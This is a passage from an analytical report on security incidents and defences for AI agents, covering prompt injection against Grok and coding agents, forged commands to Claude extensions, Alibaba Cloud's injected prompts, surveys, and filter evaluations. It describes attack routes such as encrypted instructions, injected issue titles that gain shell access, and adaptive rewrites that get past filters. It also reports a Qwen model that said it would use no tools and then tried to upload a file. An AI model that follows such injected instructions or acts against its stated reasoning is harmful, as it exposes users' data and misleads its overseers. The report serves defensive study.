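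The filters missed the encrypted instructions because they read text without running code, and reading alone cannot undo strong encryption. The contrived model in the proof by Ball and colleagues solved hidden puzzles that its filter couldn't. A chatbot with a code tool did something similar when it treated decryption as part of its task.

A page of encrypted text with directions for decrypting it is conspicuous, which gives defenders here one advantage they lack in the proof. Adversa AI recommends watching for the whole sequence of actions and holding back tool calls whose contents come from fetched or decrypted text; Grok had no effective check of that kind.

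According to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026), the attack on Grok worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Adversa AI reported the flaw on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August, when xAI had not yet issued a patch. The same method made Google's Gemini produce content it normally refuses, though it worked much less often by August than in June.

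### Tampered coding agents

In July 2025, an attacker tampered with Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, but the attempt failed because of a mistake in their code. The attacker got in with a GitHub access token (a key to the site where Amazon keeps the source code) that had broader permissions than it should have. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which went out to customers.

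Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the prompt's commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The attacker apparently wanted the AI agent to delete them. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the added code was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent as soon as the extension started. A syntax error prevented the call, so the model never received the commands.

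If the call had worked, the agent would have acted on the developer's own computer. The commands would have come from the official extension, so better resistance to text in web pages might not have helped. The missing controls were a narrower token and a check on new code before release. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to delete any copies, because they still contained the malicious code.

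Cline, another coding assistant, had a similar breach in February 2026 that reached users' computers and caused actual, though slight, harm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how it happened.

In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent, based on Claude, to sort problem reports filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands, so an outsider could write instructions in a report's title and get the agent to run code. The agent couldn't change Cline's source code, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, and that job had access to the keys for publishing them. An attacker could plant files in the shared store to run code in the release job and take the keys.

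Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its keys. It deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry that distributes Cline's command-line program, and left the exposed one active. Staff checked the registry's management page, which showed no active keys. On 17 February, someone used the exposed key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline took about eight hours to replace that version.

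*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft of the keys to 27 January. If that is right, Cline had 26 days after Khan's report to prevent the theft. Even after the theft, deleting the correct key on 9 February would have prevented the unauthorised release.

Accounts of the damage differ in tone. Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program, that the rest of the package was unchanged and that the attacker took no user data. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a blog post that describes OpenClaw as an agent with full system access and puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of machines may be lower, since one computer can download a package several times. Still, people received a powerful program they had not agreed to install. A criminal with the same key could have published something far worse,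 and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the evidence fits a security demonstration better than a criminal campaign.

Cline judged its original arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It removed the sorting agent and decided that any similar automation in future would only read data and have no shell access. It stopped using long-lived npm keys and now attaches a signed provenance record to each release, linking it to a particular version of the source code. Staff must also test that an old key no longer works instead of relying on a management page.

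### Commands that only appear to come from the user

Some attacks imitate the user and need no hostile document. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets Claude read pages and act in accounts where the user is signed in. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could start some of Claude for Chrome's tasks by forging a click. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw by examining Claude for Chrome's code.

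Claude for Chrome watches Anthropic's website for a click on a certain button, then loads one of nine built-in tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check, so a script could trigger these tasks. The flaw worked with three different Claude models. Because the model handled the tasks as Anthropic intended, The Hacker News concluded that "the bug is in the extension, not the model".

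An attacker first had to get the victim to install another extension that could run scripts on Anthropic's website. Under the default settings, the user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 under the default settings and 9.6 in that mode.

In April, the security company LayerX had demonstrated ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let another extension give Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded by restricting outside callers to the fixed list of nine tasks, which limited the damage but still allowed forged clicks. Koi had found a different flaw in the same extension, since patched, that let any website insert prompts as if the user had written them. This flaw combined an overly broad list of trusted web addresses with an ordinary bug in a component that distinguishes people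 from bots.

Manifold reported the forged clicks on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day but closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The code was unchanged in the version released on 7 July, and there was no patch as of 14 July. According to the researchers, one extra line of code that rejected clicks from scripts would have stopped the forged clicks.

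*ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) demonstrated a more powerful attack. The attack used Dispatch, a feature that lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. An extension that controlled Anthropic's website could give the agent commands and click the approval buttons itself, bypassing the person who was supposed to review each action.

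The model's judgement also mattered here, unlike with the forged clicks. Claude at first hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, but went ahead after the researchers, posing as the user, reassured it. The package only opened Calculator, but another could have run harmful code. The extension and Claude Desktop didn't have to be on the same computer. If an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a malicious extension on the employee's home computer could reach company files. A company that doesn't know about the personal account, an example of shadow AI, has little chance of preventing this.

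Weizman's employer, Forever Security, reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman argues that the real problem is the design, because other Claude features also treat a signed-in web session as evidence that the user authorised a command on the computer.

### Hostile instructions from a verified source

In December 2026, an official tool from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, returned text asking AI agents for information about their users' computers. The attempt was seen in actual use, and it is unusual because the company admitted responsibility. A developer reported on a Chinese forum that ordinary cloud queries had started to fail after about an hour. Some returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent running them (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*,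 2026).

The text contained requests for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the email address attached to the developer's code and the location of the project's repository. Other requests covered the AI model in use, the agent's task and instructions, and the tools it could use. None of this was needed to answer the queries. Knowing an agent's instructions and tools would also help an attacker write an injection for it.

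The developer sent no information and never contacted the address in the text. No agent is known to have disclosed any information, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. An agent that complied could have disclosed data from the local files and settings it had access to.

The developer ran several checks to find out where the text came from. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and nothing on the computer could have altered the traffic in between. A separate program received the same text, but only when it identified itself exactly as the official tool did. The developer ran these checks on one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud's statement largely settled the matter.

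The company said the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, which it triggered because an agent was making too many requests. That doesn't explain why a single request could also produce the text, unless the developer's account was still flagged from the earlier hour of heavy use. Alibaba Cloud promised to stop sending such prompts and to use countermeasures only when it had firm proof of abuse.

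The certificate correctly proved who sent the message, but a certificate doesn't show that an agent should follow the message's instructions. Neither do the signatures and provenance records that protect a software release from tampering. If the company with the email assistant connects it to a well-known calendar service, checking the service's identity won't protect the company from what the service's owner decides to do. The company would also need a rule, enforced outside the model, that a tool's output can't authorise the assistant to disclose anything.

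### A downloaded model under suspicion

In another Alibaba case, from October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. This case is harder to grade because researchers observed the behaviour but did not show that an adversary was behind it or that it could be triggered reliably.

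*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, describes an incident in which Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, looked for programs that could transfer them, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address. Just beforehand, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

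Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and running the same prompt again produced a correct answer. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such calls. A company that tested the model a few hundred times before adopting it would almost certainly see none.

Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) notes that many people wondered whether this was a backdoor. The destination makes that suspicion reasonable, but a model might also reproduce an address and a sequence of commands from its training data. In either case, an attempt to send a harmless test string is weak evidence of theft. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) also reports that the accusation came from a competitor.

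Whatever the cause, the upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet. Cohere warned that it would have succeeded on a developer's laptop with normal network access. A company can block a sandbox's internet access without knowing whether its model has a backdoor, which the theory suggests may be impossible to find out.

### Losses in the autumn of 2026

The confirmed losses from the autumn look less like laboratory attacks. Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, reports that a flaw in Grok Build, SpaceXSI's coding agent, exposed sensitive data from thousands of users, including SpaceXSI itself. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, blames the default settings. The leak was a configuration failure that didn't require an adversary to fool the model. It counts as harm because private data left its owners'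 control, even if nobody misused it.

The three breached inference providers that Dragos found also belong here, since the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts.

*AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger theft by a criminal operation that used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models to carry out its attacks. The case falls outside the subject of this report because the models were the attackers' tools, not their targets. Such thefts show how cheaply people can now attack ordinary systems, but they provide no evidence about how easily an outsider can turn a company's own assistant against it.

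None of these losses depended on prompt injection. That might mean criminals rarely succeed with it, or that its victims rarely find out. In the Grok attack, an attacker could steal a user's entire conversation after the user made a routine request for a summary. A stolen contract may leave no sign like the strange payment that eventually exposes a stolen credit card.

### How cases become public

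Organisations that notice a theft often have reasons to keep quiet, while researchers need something new to publish. The first zero-click attack on a major assistant gets worldwide coverage, but a common flaw such as an access key with excessive permissions gets none. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four demonstrations by separate teams in about ten days of July. That count reflects how busy researchers were and is weak evidence of how much crime took place.

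Many who publish flaws also sell protection against them. Adversa AI and Forever Security both invite readers of their reports to book a product demonstration, and Cohere competes with Alibaba. These commercial interests give them a reason to stress severity, though they don't make the findings false. Some cases have better corroboration than others. The Hacker News independently inspected the Claude extension, and Amazon, Cline and Alibaba Cloud all confirmed what had happened to their products. The only source for the 40% success rate against Grok is the researchers who found the attack.

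The affected companies have the opposite incentive, to play down the harm. Cline emphasised that the extra program was harmless, and Alibaba Cloud called its own injection a security measure. Microsoft was best placed to know whether anybody had exploited EchoLeak, but it also had an interest in finding that nobody had.

The dates in these reports show how long companies took to act:

| Flaw | Reported to the company | Outcome |
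|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | Patch finished in May |
| Cline's sorting agent | 1 January 2026 | Removed after 39 days, within 30 minutes of public disclosure |
| Claude Dispatch | 14 May 2026 | Retirement planned for the end of October |
| Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome | 21 May 2026 | No patch after 54 days |
| Grok chat histories | 3 June 2026 | Attack still worked after 77 days |

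Cline's delay was a governance failure, since the eventual fix took half an hour and the company had no formal process for handling such reports. The other delays are harder to judge, because a change to how an assistant handles outside text can affect every user and may need more testing than removing one internal agent. Slow responses are also probably overrepresented among reported cases, because an unpatched flaw is more newsworthy than one fixed in a week.

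### Sorting the cases by cause

For each case, one can ask whether the actual or potential harm would still have been possible without a particular weakness. The three weaknesses that matter here are the model's tendency to follow the wrong instructions, access beyond what the task needed, and ordinary software mistakes that could also occur in a product without AI. A case can depend on several of these.

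| Case | Grade | Model's own weakness | Excess access | Ordinary software failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Flaw shown by researchers | Necessary | Necessary: a way to send data out | Necessary: gaps in link redaction |
| Grok chat histories | Flaw shown by researchers | Necessary | Necessary: could send data to an address chosen by a web page | None known |
| Amazon Q extension | Attempt seen in use | Untested, because the commands never reached the model | Necessary: the broad GitHub token | Necessary: automatic release of the altered code |
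| Cline | Harm done to a victim | Necessary | Necessary: shell commands | Necessary: the shared file store and the surviving key |
| Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome | Flaw shown by researchers | Not necessary | Needed only for reading without approval | Necessary: no check on clicks |
| Claude Dispatch | Flaw shown by researchers | Necessary in the demonstration | Necessary: a web session could control the computer | Necessary: no proof that the user gave the command |
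| Alibaba Cloud | Attempt seen in use | Would have been necessary | Would have been necessary: local data | None, since the company sent the text deliberately |
| Grok Build | Harm done to a victim | Not necessary | Not established | Necessary: the default settings |

The Qwen case is missing because its cause is unknown. These eight cases are not a random sample, so the number of entries in each column doesn't show how common each cause is.

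For the access column, a fairer test than hindsight is whether the product could have done its advertised job without the access that led to harm. Harm alone doesn't show that access was excessive, because removing all access would prevent almost any attack. Cline's agent could have sorted problem reports without running shell commands, and Grok can summarise a page without sending a conversation to an address that the page supplies. People use Claude for Chrome and Copilot to work with their email and documents, so that access isn't excessive in the same sense, although Copilot didn't need a way to send the data to strangers.

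Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, similarly distinguishes bugs, which vendors can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which patches don't change. In Borah's view, judging Claude for Chrome like any other extension led to two successful rounds of patches in 2026 but didn't reduce exposure. That seems too harsh, since restricting outside callers to nine fixed tasks stopped them from writing Claude's instructions. But whoever finds the next bug will again have a route to the user's email.

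After the tampered release, Amazon Q also had prompt injection flaws like those seen in laboratory tests. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes files that could make the assistant run certain commands without user confirmation. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) described a flaw that let a malicious project's configuration files run commands automatically if the user had agreed to trust the project. A model that always resisted prompt injection would have prevented the first problem but not the second.

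Amazon replaced a token, Cline removed an agent and Anthropic restricted what outside callers could start, all without changing a model. These fixes are weak evidence that models are rarely at fault, because companies would probably repair the surrounding software first even if the model were at fault. Retraining a model takes much longer, and as the contests showed, even a model trained to resist injection still follows some hostile instructions.

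## Surveys of breached organisations and their AI governance

Surveys cover hundreds of organisations, but in much less detail than case reports. One of the best known is an annual study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute, a research company, carries out for IBM. IBM interprets the latest results as support for the view that most AI breaches are ordinary failures of access, configuration and suppliers.

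For the 2026 edition, Ponemon studied 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) sponsored the research, analysed the results and published them in July. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), which examines the full report, adds that Ponemon conducted 3,558 interviews across 17 industries and 16 countries and regions.

In the study, attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, for example to impersonate someone. The study separately measured breaches of an organisation's own AI models or applications, the subject of this report. More than 20% of organisations had one, up from 13% a year earlier. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the share at 21% and describes these as incidents that compromised AI systems, training data or infrastructure.

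### Policies, approvals and shadow AI

IBM's public pages give the 2026 figures for AI breaches and access controls. The other 2026 figures come from Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) and Emerging Europe, which quote the full report. The earlier figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which covered 600 organisations.

| What organisations reported | 2025 study | 2026 study |
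|---|---|---|
| A breach of AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| A security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| No AI governance policy in force | 63% | 68% |
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |
| Governance and security teams working together | Not asked | 19% |

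The share without a policy in force includes organisations that were still writing one. Between the two studies, the share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%, while the share with one in development rose from 22% to 33%. The share with a finished policy therefore fell, even though a larger share had at least started one.

Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so the rise from 63% to 68% doesn't mean that anyone abandoned a policy. Even with random samples of this size, a difference of about 5 points could easily be chance. The rise in AI breaches from 13% to 21% would be too large to be chance if the samples were random, but they weren't. IBM warns in its 2025 methodology that margins of error don't apply and that the sample probably favours organisations with more mature security programmes.

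The apparent fall in approval requirements is even less certain. In the 2025 report, the 45% covers only organisations with a governance policy, which were 37% of the sample, so about 17% of all the organisations required strict approval (0.45 × 0.37). Security Management presents the 38% for 2026 as a share of all organisations. If that is right, approval requirements became much more common, but if IBM again counted only organisations with a policy, they fell to about 12% of the sample (0.38 × 0.32). The same doubt applies to audits and adversarial testing, because the 2025 figures for those also cover only organisations with a policy.

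Wording also affects the figures. The 2025 report gives different results for two descriptions that sound nearly the same: 63% of organisations have no policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, and, a few pages later, 87% have no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk.

In Ponemon's survey, 19% of respondents reported coordination between governance and security teams, which fits RK's complaint that security engineers often hear about an AI agent only after it is live. But respondents could choose several answers from a list of governance practices. As Emerging Europe points out, the other 81% didn't report coordination, but that doesn't mean they keep the teams apart.

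The largest change is in shadow AI. Of the 2026 incidents that involved it, 49% led to data loss or compromise and about one in five led to a regulatory fine. An employee who pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot sends them outside the organisation's control, even if no adversary fools a model. These incidents support the governance explanation more directly than the figures on policies do, although some of the increase could come from organisations looking harder for unapproved tools.

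### Where the attackers got in

According to IBM, the most common causes of AI breaches were cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads (27%) and compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data and commands (27%). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes many AI breaches to "structural weaknesses in the enterprise environment" rather than to flaws in a specific model. Kiteworks, a company that sells data controls, quotes the full report's stronger conclusion that the causes indicate "governance failures — not model risk" in *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026).

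The figures don't justify such a sharp contrast. Even if no organisation reported both causes, the two cover only 54% of the affected organisations, so at least 46% reported neither.

The choice of categories may also have affected the ranking in the 2025 report. Supply-chain compromise, which included applications, APIs and plug-ins, came first at 30%. The report split attacks on the model into four categories: model inversion (24%), evasion (21%), prompt injection (17%) and data poisoning (15%). Because organisations could choose several answers, the share that reported at least one attack on the model could have been anywhere from 24% to 77%, so these attacks might have come first if the report had counted them as one category.

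Some of those answers may be unreliable. Model inversion means reconstructing training data from a model's outputs. A rate of 24% seems high for an attack that appears in none of the case reports in the previous section, and some interviewees may have used the term for any chatbot that revealed private information. A breach may also have fit more than one label. Cline's, for example, began with an injected instruction and ended with a stolen publishing key, so it could count as prompt injection or as a compromised application.

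Attacks on the model were also among the most expensive. According to Emerging Europe, the average cost of a breach was $6.07 million for model inversion, $5.89 million for prompt injection, $5.25 million for cloud misconfigurations, and $4.37 million for compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins. About 126 organisations had an AI breach, and the most common types affected 27% of them. Each average therefore comes from at most about 34 organisations, so a few very expensive breaches could have changed the order.

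IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors, and suggested that the main problem is how organisations manage AI after deploying it. Similar rates could equally mean that both kinds of model have the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues found some support for that in their red-teaming contest, where one style of attack worked on nine models.

The survey is therefore evidence that ordinary failures are common in AI breaches, but it does not show that models are rarely at fault. An attack that uses a compromised plug-in to deliver hostile text to a model may still depend on the model following the instructions in that text.

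### From missing controls to a cause

IBM (2025) stated that ungoverned AI systems "are more likely to be breached". Nearly every organisation with an AI breach lacked proper access controls (97% in the 2025 results, now 92%), but these figures can't establish that the lack of controls caused the breaches without data on how many organisations without an AI breach also lacked them.

The odds ratio makes this comparison. Among 100 organisations with an AI breach, 92 lacked controls and 8 had them, so the odds of lacking controls were 92 to 8, or 11.5. Suppose that 90 of every 100 unaffected organisations also lacked them, which gives odds of 90 to 10, or 9:

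odds ratio = 11.5 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.3

A ratio of 1 would mean no association, so this association would be weak. If only 60 of every 100 unaffected organisations lacked controls, their odds of lacking them would be 1.5 and the ratio would be about 7.7, a strong association. If 95 of every 100 lacked controls, the ratio would be about 0.6, and AI breaches would be more common among organisations that had controls. The 92% figure is compatible with all three cases.

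The study can't show which is closest to the truth, because it has no comparison group of organisations without a breach. It does allow a rough comparison among breached organisations. IBM reports that only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% didn't. That 60% includes organisations with AI breaches. If x is the share that lacked controls among the others, then

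0.21 × 92% + 0.79 × x = 60%

which makes x about 51% and the odds ratio about 11. This is better evidence for IBM's position than the 92% alone, but it has several weaknesses:

- The 92% refers to organisations without "proper" controls, while the 40% refers to those that used any. An organisation with poor controls could count as lacking them in one figure and having them in the other, which would inflate the ratio.
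- People judge controls differently after a breach. An organisation whose AI has just been compromised has good reason to call its controls inadequate, while one that nobody has attacked may think similar controls are fine.
- Some organisations in the comparison group may use little AI. They would have few controls and little for anyone to attack, which would make the ratio too low.
- Everyone in the comparison group had suffered some other breach, so they may have had worse security than organisations in general.

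A real association still wouldn't prove that the controls prevent breaches, since organisations that restrict access to AI probably take other precautions too.

According to Emerging Europe, the report's "proper AI access controls" include role-based access, which gives people only the permissions their job requires, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. At the company with the email assistant, these would make it harder for an outsider with a stolen password to use the assistant, but they wouldn't stop it from reading a hostile email after an employee had logged in. Limits on which files the assistant can open and where it can send them would reduce the damage, but an organisation could have role-based access and multifactor authentication without those limits.

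IBM also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its page for the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) places recommendations about identity and data security beside links to products it sells for those purposes. This is a reason to be careful when IBM presents an association as a cause.

IBM's cost estimates suggest a limited role for written policies. In the 2025 report, AI governance policies were associated with breaches that cost $147,097 less, about 3% of the average. Employee training was associated with a larger reduction of $192,266. IBM looked at each factor separately, so neither figure shows how much an organisation would save by adopting the measure.

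### Organisations that had not necessarily been breached

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with Accenture, surveyed a broader sample. In it, 64% of respondents reported that their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. In the 2026 survey, 40% said their organisation reviewed its tools periodically and 24% said it assessed them only once.

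This does not necessarily contradict IBM's finding that approval requirements became less common, because an organisation can assess a tool's security without requiring anyone's approval, or require approval without testing the tool. The respondents behind the 64% figure also differed from IBM's. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026) describes them as 804 senior executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector leaders in 92 countries. Because the two surveys asked about different things, comparing the 64% with IBM's 38% does not show that breached organisations have weaker controls.

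The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covers businesses with and without breaches. A summary, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, but only 24% of these had cyber security measures to manage its risks. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that a third of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI had no plans to introduce such measures.

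If the other 76% were typical of organisations without an AI breach, the odds ratio for IBM's 92% would be about 3.6, a moderate association between the made-up ratios of 1.3 and 7.7. But the British survey asked about any security practice for AI, while IBM asked about access controls. The British figure also includes businesses that were only considering AI and had no AI to protect yet.

The British results also show why comparing businesses with and without controls can mislead. Breaches were more common among medium (65%) and large businesses (69%) than among micro businesses (42%). Large businesses probably also have more security controls, because they can afford specialists. The comparison could therefore make controls look harmful, even if they helped every business that used them. NCC Group's *UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk* notes that the survey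 captures only incidents that organisations could identify and were willing to report. Better monitoring finds more incidents, so it can also raise the reported breach rate.

### Comparing organisations by how much access AI has

One survey does compare incident rates by how much access organisations gave their AI systems. Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access software, commissioned interviews with 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. Of the organisations whose AI systems had more privileges than they needed, 76% had a confirmed or suspected AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those whose AI had only the access its task required. Teleport's chief executive attributed the danger to "the access we're giving it" rather than to AI itself.

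The incident rate is about 4.5 times as high in the first group, and the odds ratio is about 15. The overall rate was 59%, so if every organisation belonged to one of the two groups, about 59 of the 205 limited their AI to the access it needed. Only about ten of those would have had an incident, given their 17% rate. Even so, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

But Teleport's survey defines an incident loosely. *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026) splits the 59% into 35% with confirmed incidents and 24% who only suspected that AI was involved. Respondents worried most that AI would confidently make a wrong configuration change, which can happen without an adversary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* (2026) reports that the survey covered US leaders and counted uses as varied as AI agents, compliance automation and incident detection. Teleport's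 incidents therefore aren't equivalent to the breaches of AI models and applications that IBM reported.

Organisations that use AI heavily may also give it more access and have more incidents because it does more work. Another of the survey's results suggests this, since organisations confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Confidence probably doesn't cause incidents, and Pitts suggests that confident organisations are more likely to have deployed complex agents without securing them properly.

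Heavy use could explain the whole gap only if it were far more common among organisations with over-privileged AI. Even if every heavy user had an incident and nobody else did, 76% of those organisations would have to be heavy users, compared with 17% of the others. Excessive access therefore seems likely to cause some of the difference. Hindsight could still exaggerate its effect, since managers are more likely to decide that an AI system had too much access after it has caused an incident, such as deleting a database.

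Pitts goes too far in claiming that least privilege can reduce incident rates "by up to 4.5x", because the survey didn't follow any organisation before and after it restricted access. The survey is still better evidence than IBM's 92%, because it compares organisations with and without the control. It also covers what the AI itself can do, which is more relevant to the risk from a hostile email than whether employees log in with a second proof of identity.

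A stronger study would first record each organisation's controls and use of AI, then count its incidents over the following year. Ponemon has shown that it can return to the same organisations. IBM reports that 456 of the 602 took part in a follow-up study in May 2026 on topics such as planned security spending.

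## Tests of the controls that protect running systems

Researchers test a defence by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, then counting how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes. These experiments can show whether the defence itself makes a difference, whereas surveys can show only that organisations with tighter controls report fewer incidents. Most of the tests use AgentDojo, which simulates an office, bank, travel agency and messaging service, or a benchmark built on it.

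### Filters and false alarms

A filter, usually a small language model, inspects each email, web page or tool output before the assistant reads it. Some filters discard anything that looks like an injection, while others try to cut out the hostile sentences and pass on the rest. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose the company with the email assistant receives a million emails a year, 100 of them hostile, and its filter catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

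0.99 × 100 = 99 attacks caught

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one in a hundred flagged emails is an attack. Discarding every flagged email would block 99 hostile messages but also keep about 10,000 genuine ones from the assistant.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how filters that block attacks affect an agent's ability to complete 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task contained at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a filter, 10.0% with a filter called PIGuard and none with another, ProtectAI. Both filters stopped nearly every attack, but they also blocked instructions that the agent needed.

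A milder filter, PromptGuard 2, did no harm when there was no attack. Under attack, the agent completed only 20.8% of its tasks, because the filter discarded whole items rather than just the hostile sentences in them. Attacks succeeded 27.2% of the time, compared with 37.8% without the filter. An adversary who only wanted to disrupt the company's work could deliberately trigger such a filter.

These attacks all used one well-known template. *AutoDojo* tested filters against attacks that a language model rewrote up to six times, using only the knowledge of whether each version had worked. The attacker didn't know which defence it faced. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

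| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Rewritten attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Vague user requests also weakened the filters. Rewritten attacks succeeded against PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the task, and 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to the content. In the second case, the adversary can describe the harmful action as routine business, which leaves no command for the filter to detect.

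In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Willison applies his objection to 99% defences to filters as well, calling them "effectively worthless" at that rate. The PIGuard results support him, since its perfect score against the fixed attack disappeared after a handful of revisions to the attack. But his conclusion is too strong for less careful adversaries. Most of the planted instructions found by web scans use stock phrases, and the people who wrote them apparently never tested them. A filter should stop many of those, but it offers little protection against an attacker who wants this company's contracts and can practise on a copy of the same product.

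Google uses filters as one of several defences in its office products. Gavish describes simulated attacks on Gmail and Docs with each defence switched on and off. This is the right way to find out what each defence contributes, but Gavish gives no results.

### Twelve published defences and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks designed for each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

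The summary in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists the defeated defences as including filters, models trained to resist injection, and prompts that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. The prompt-based defences were inexpensive but achieved little even against fixed attacks. In Li and colleagues' tests, marking untrusted text lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o only from 37.8% to 27.6%.

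The original developers had mostly tested against fixed attacks, so the numbers they reported may have been accurate. The summary describes a detector that perfectly separated hostile from harmless text on standard tests but missed 69% of the hostile text on another set. A simple adaptation got everything past it.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers far more resources than a typical criminal would use against one inbox. *AutoDojo* describes some of those attackers as having full knowledge of the defence and access to the model's weights, often with a person helping. The 90% figure therefore describes a worst case, not the share of hostile emails that would ordinarily get through. But *AutoDojo*'s own attacker had none of those advantages and still got past several defences, at lower rates.

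### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools or documents has no authority. If the developer tells the assistant to answer employees' questions and a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward a contract, the model should treat that instruction as information about what the email says, not as a command.

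To train the model, the developer gives untrusted text its own labelled place in the input, plants instructions there, and collects two responses to each example, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the planted instructions. Training makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. *SecPO* (2026) makes the examples harder by searching for wording that fools the current version of the model, with 240 tries for each example. It saves the results so that developers can train other models without repeating the search.

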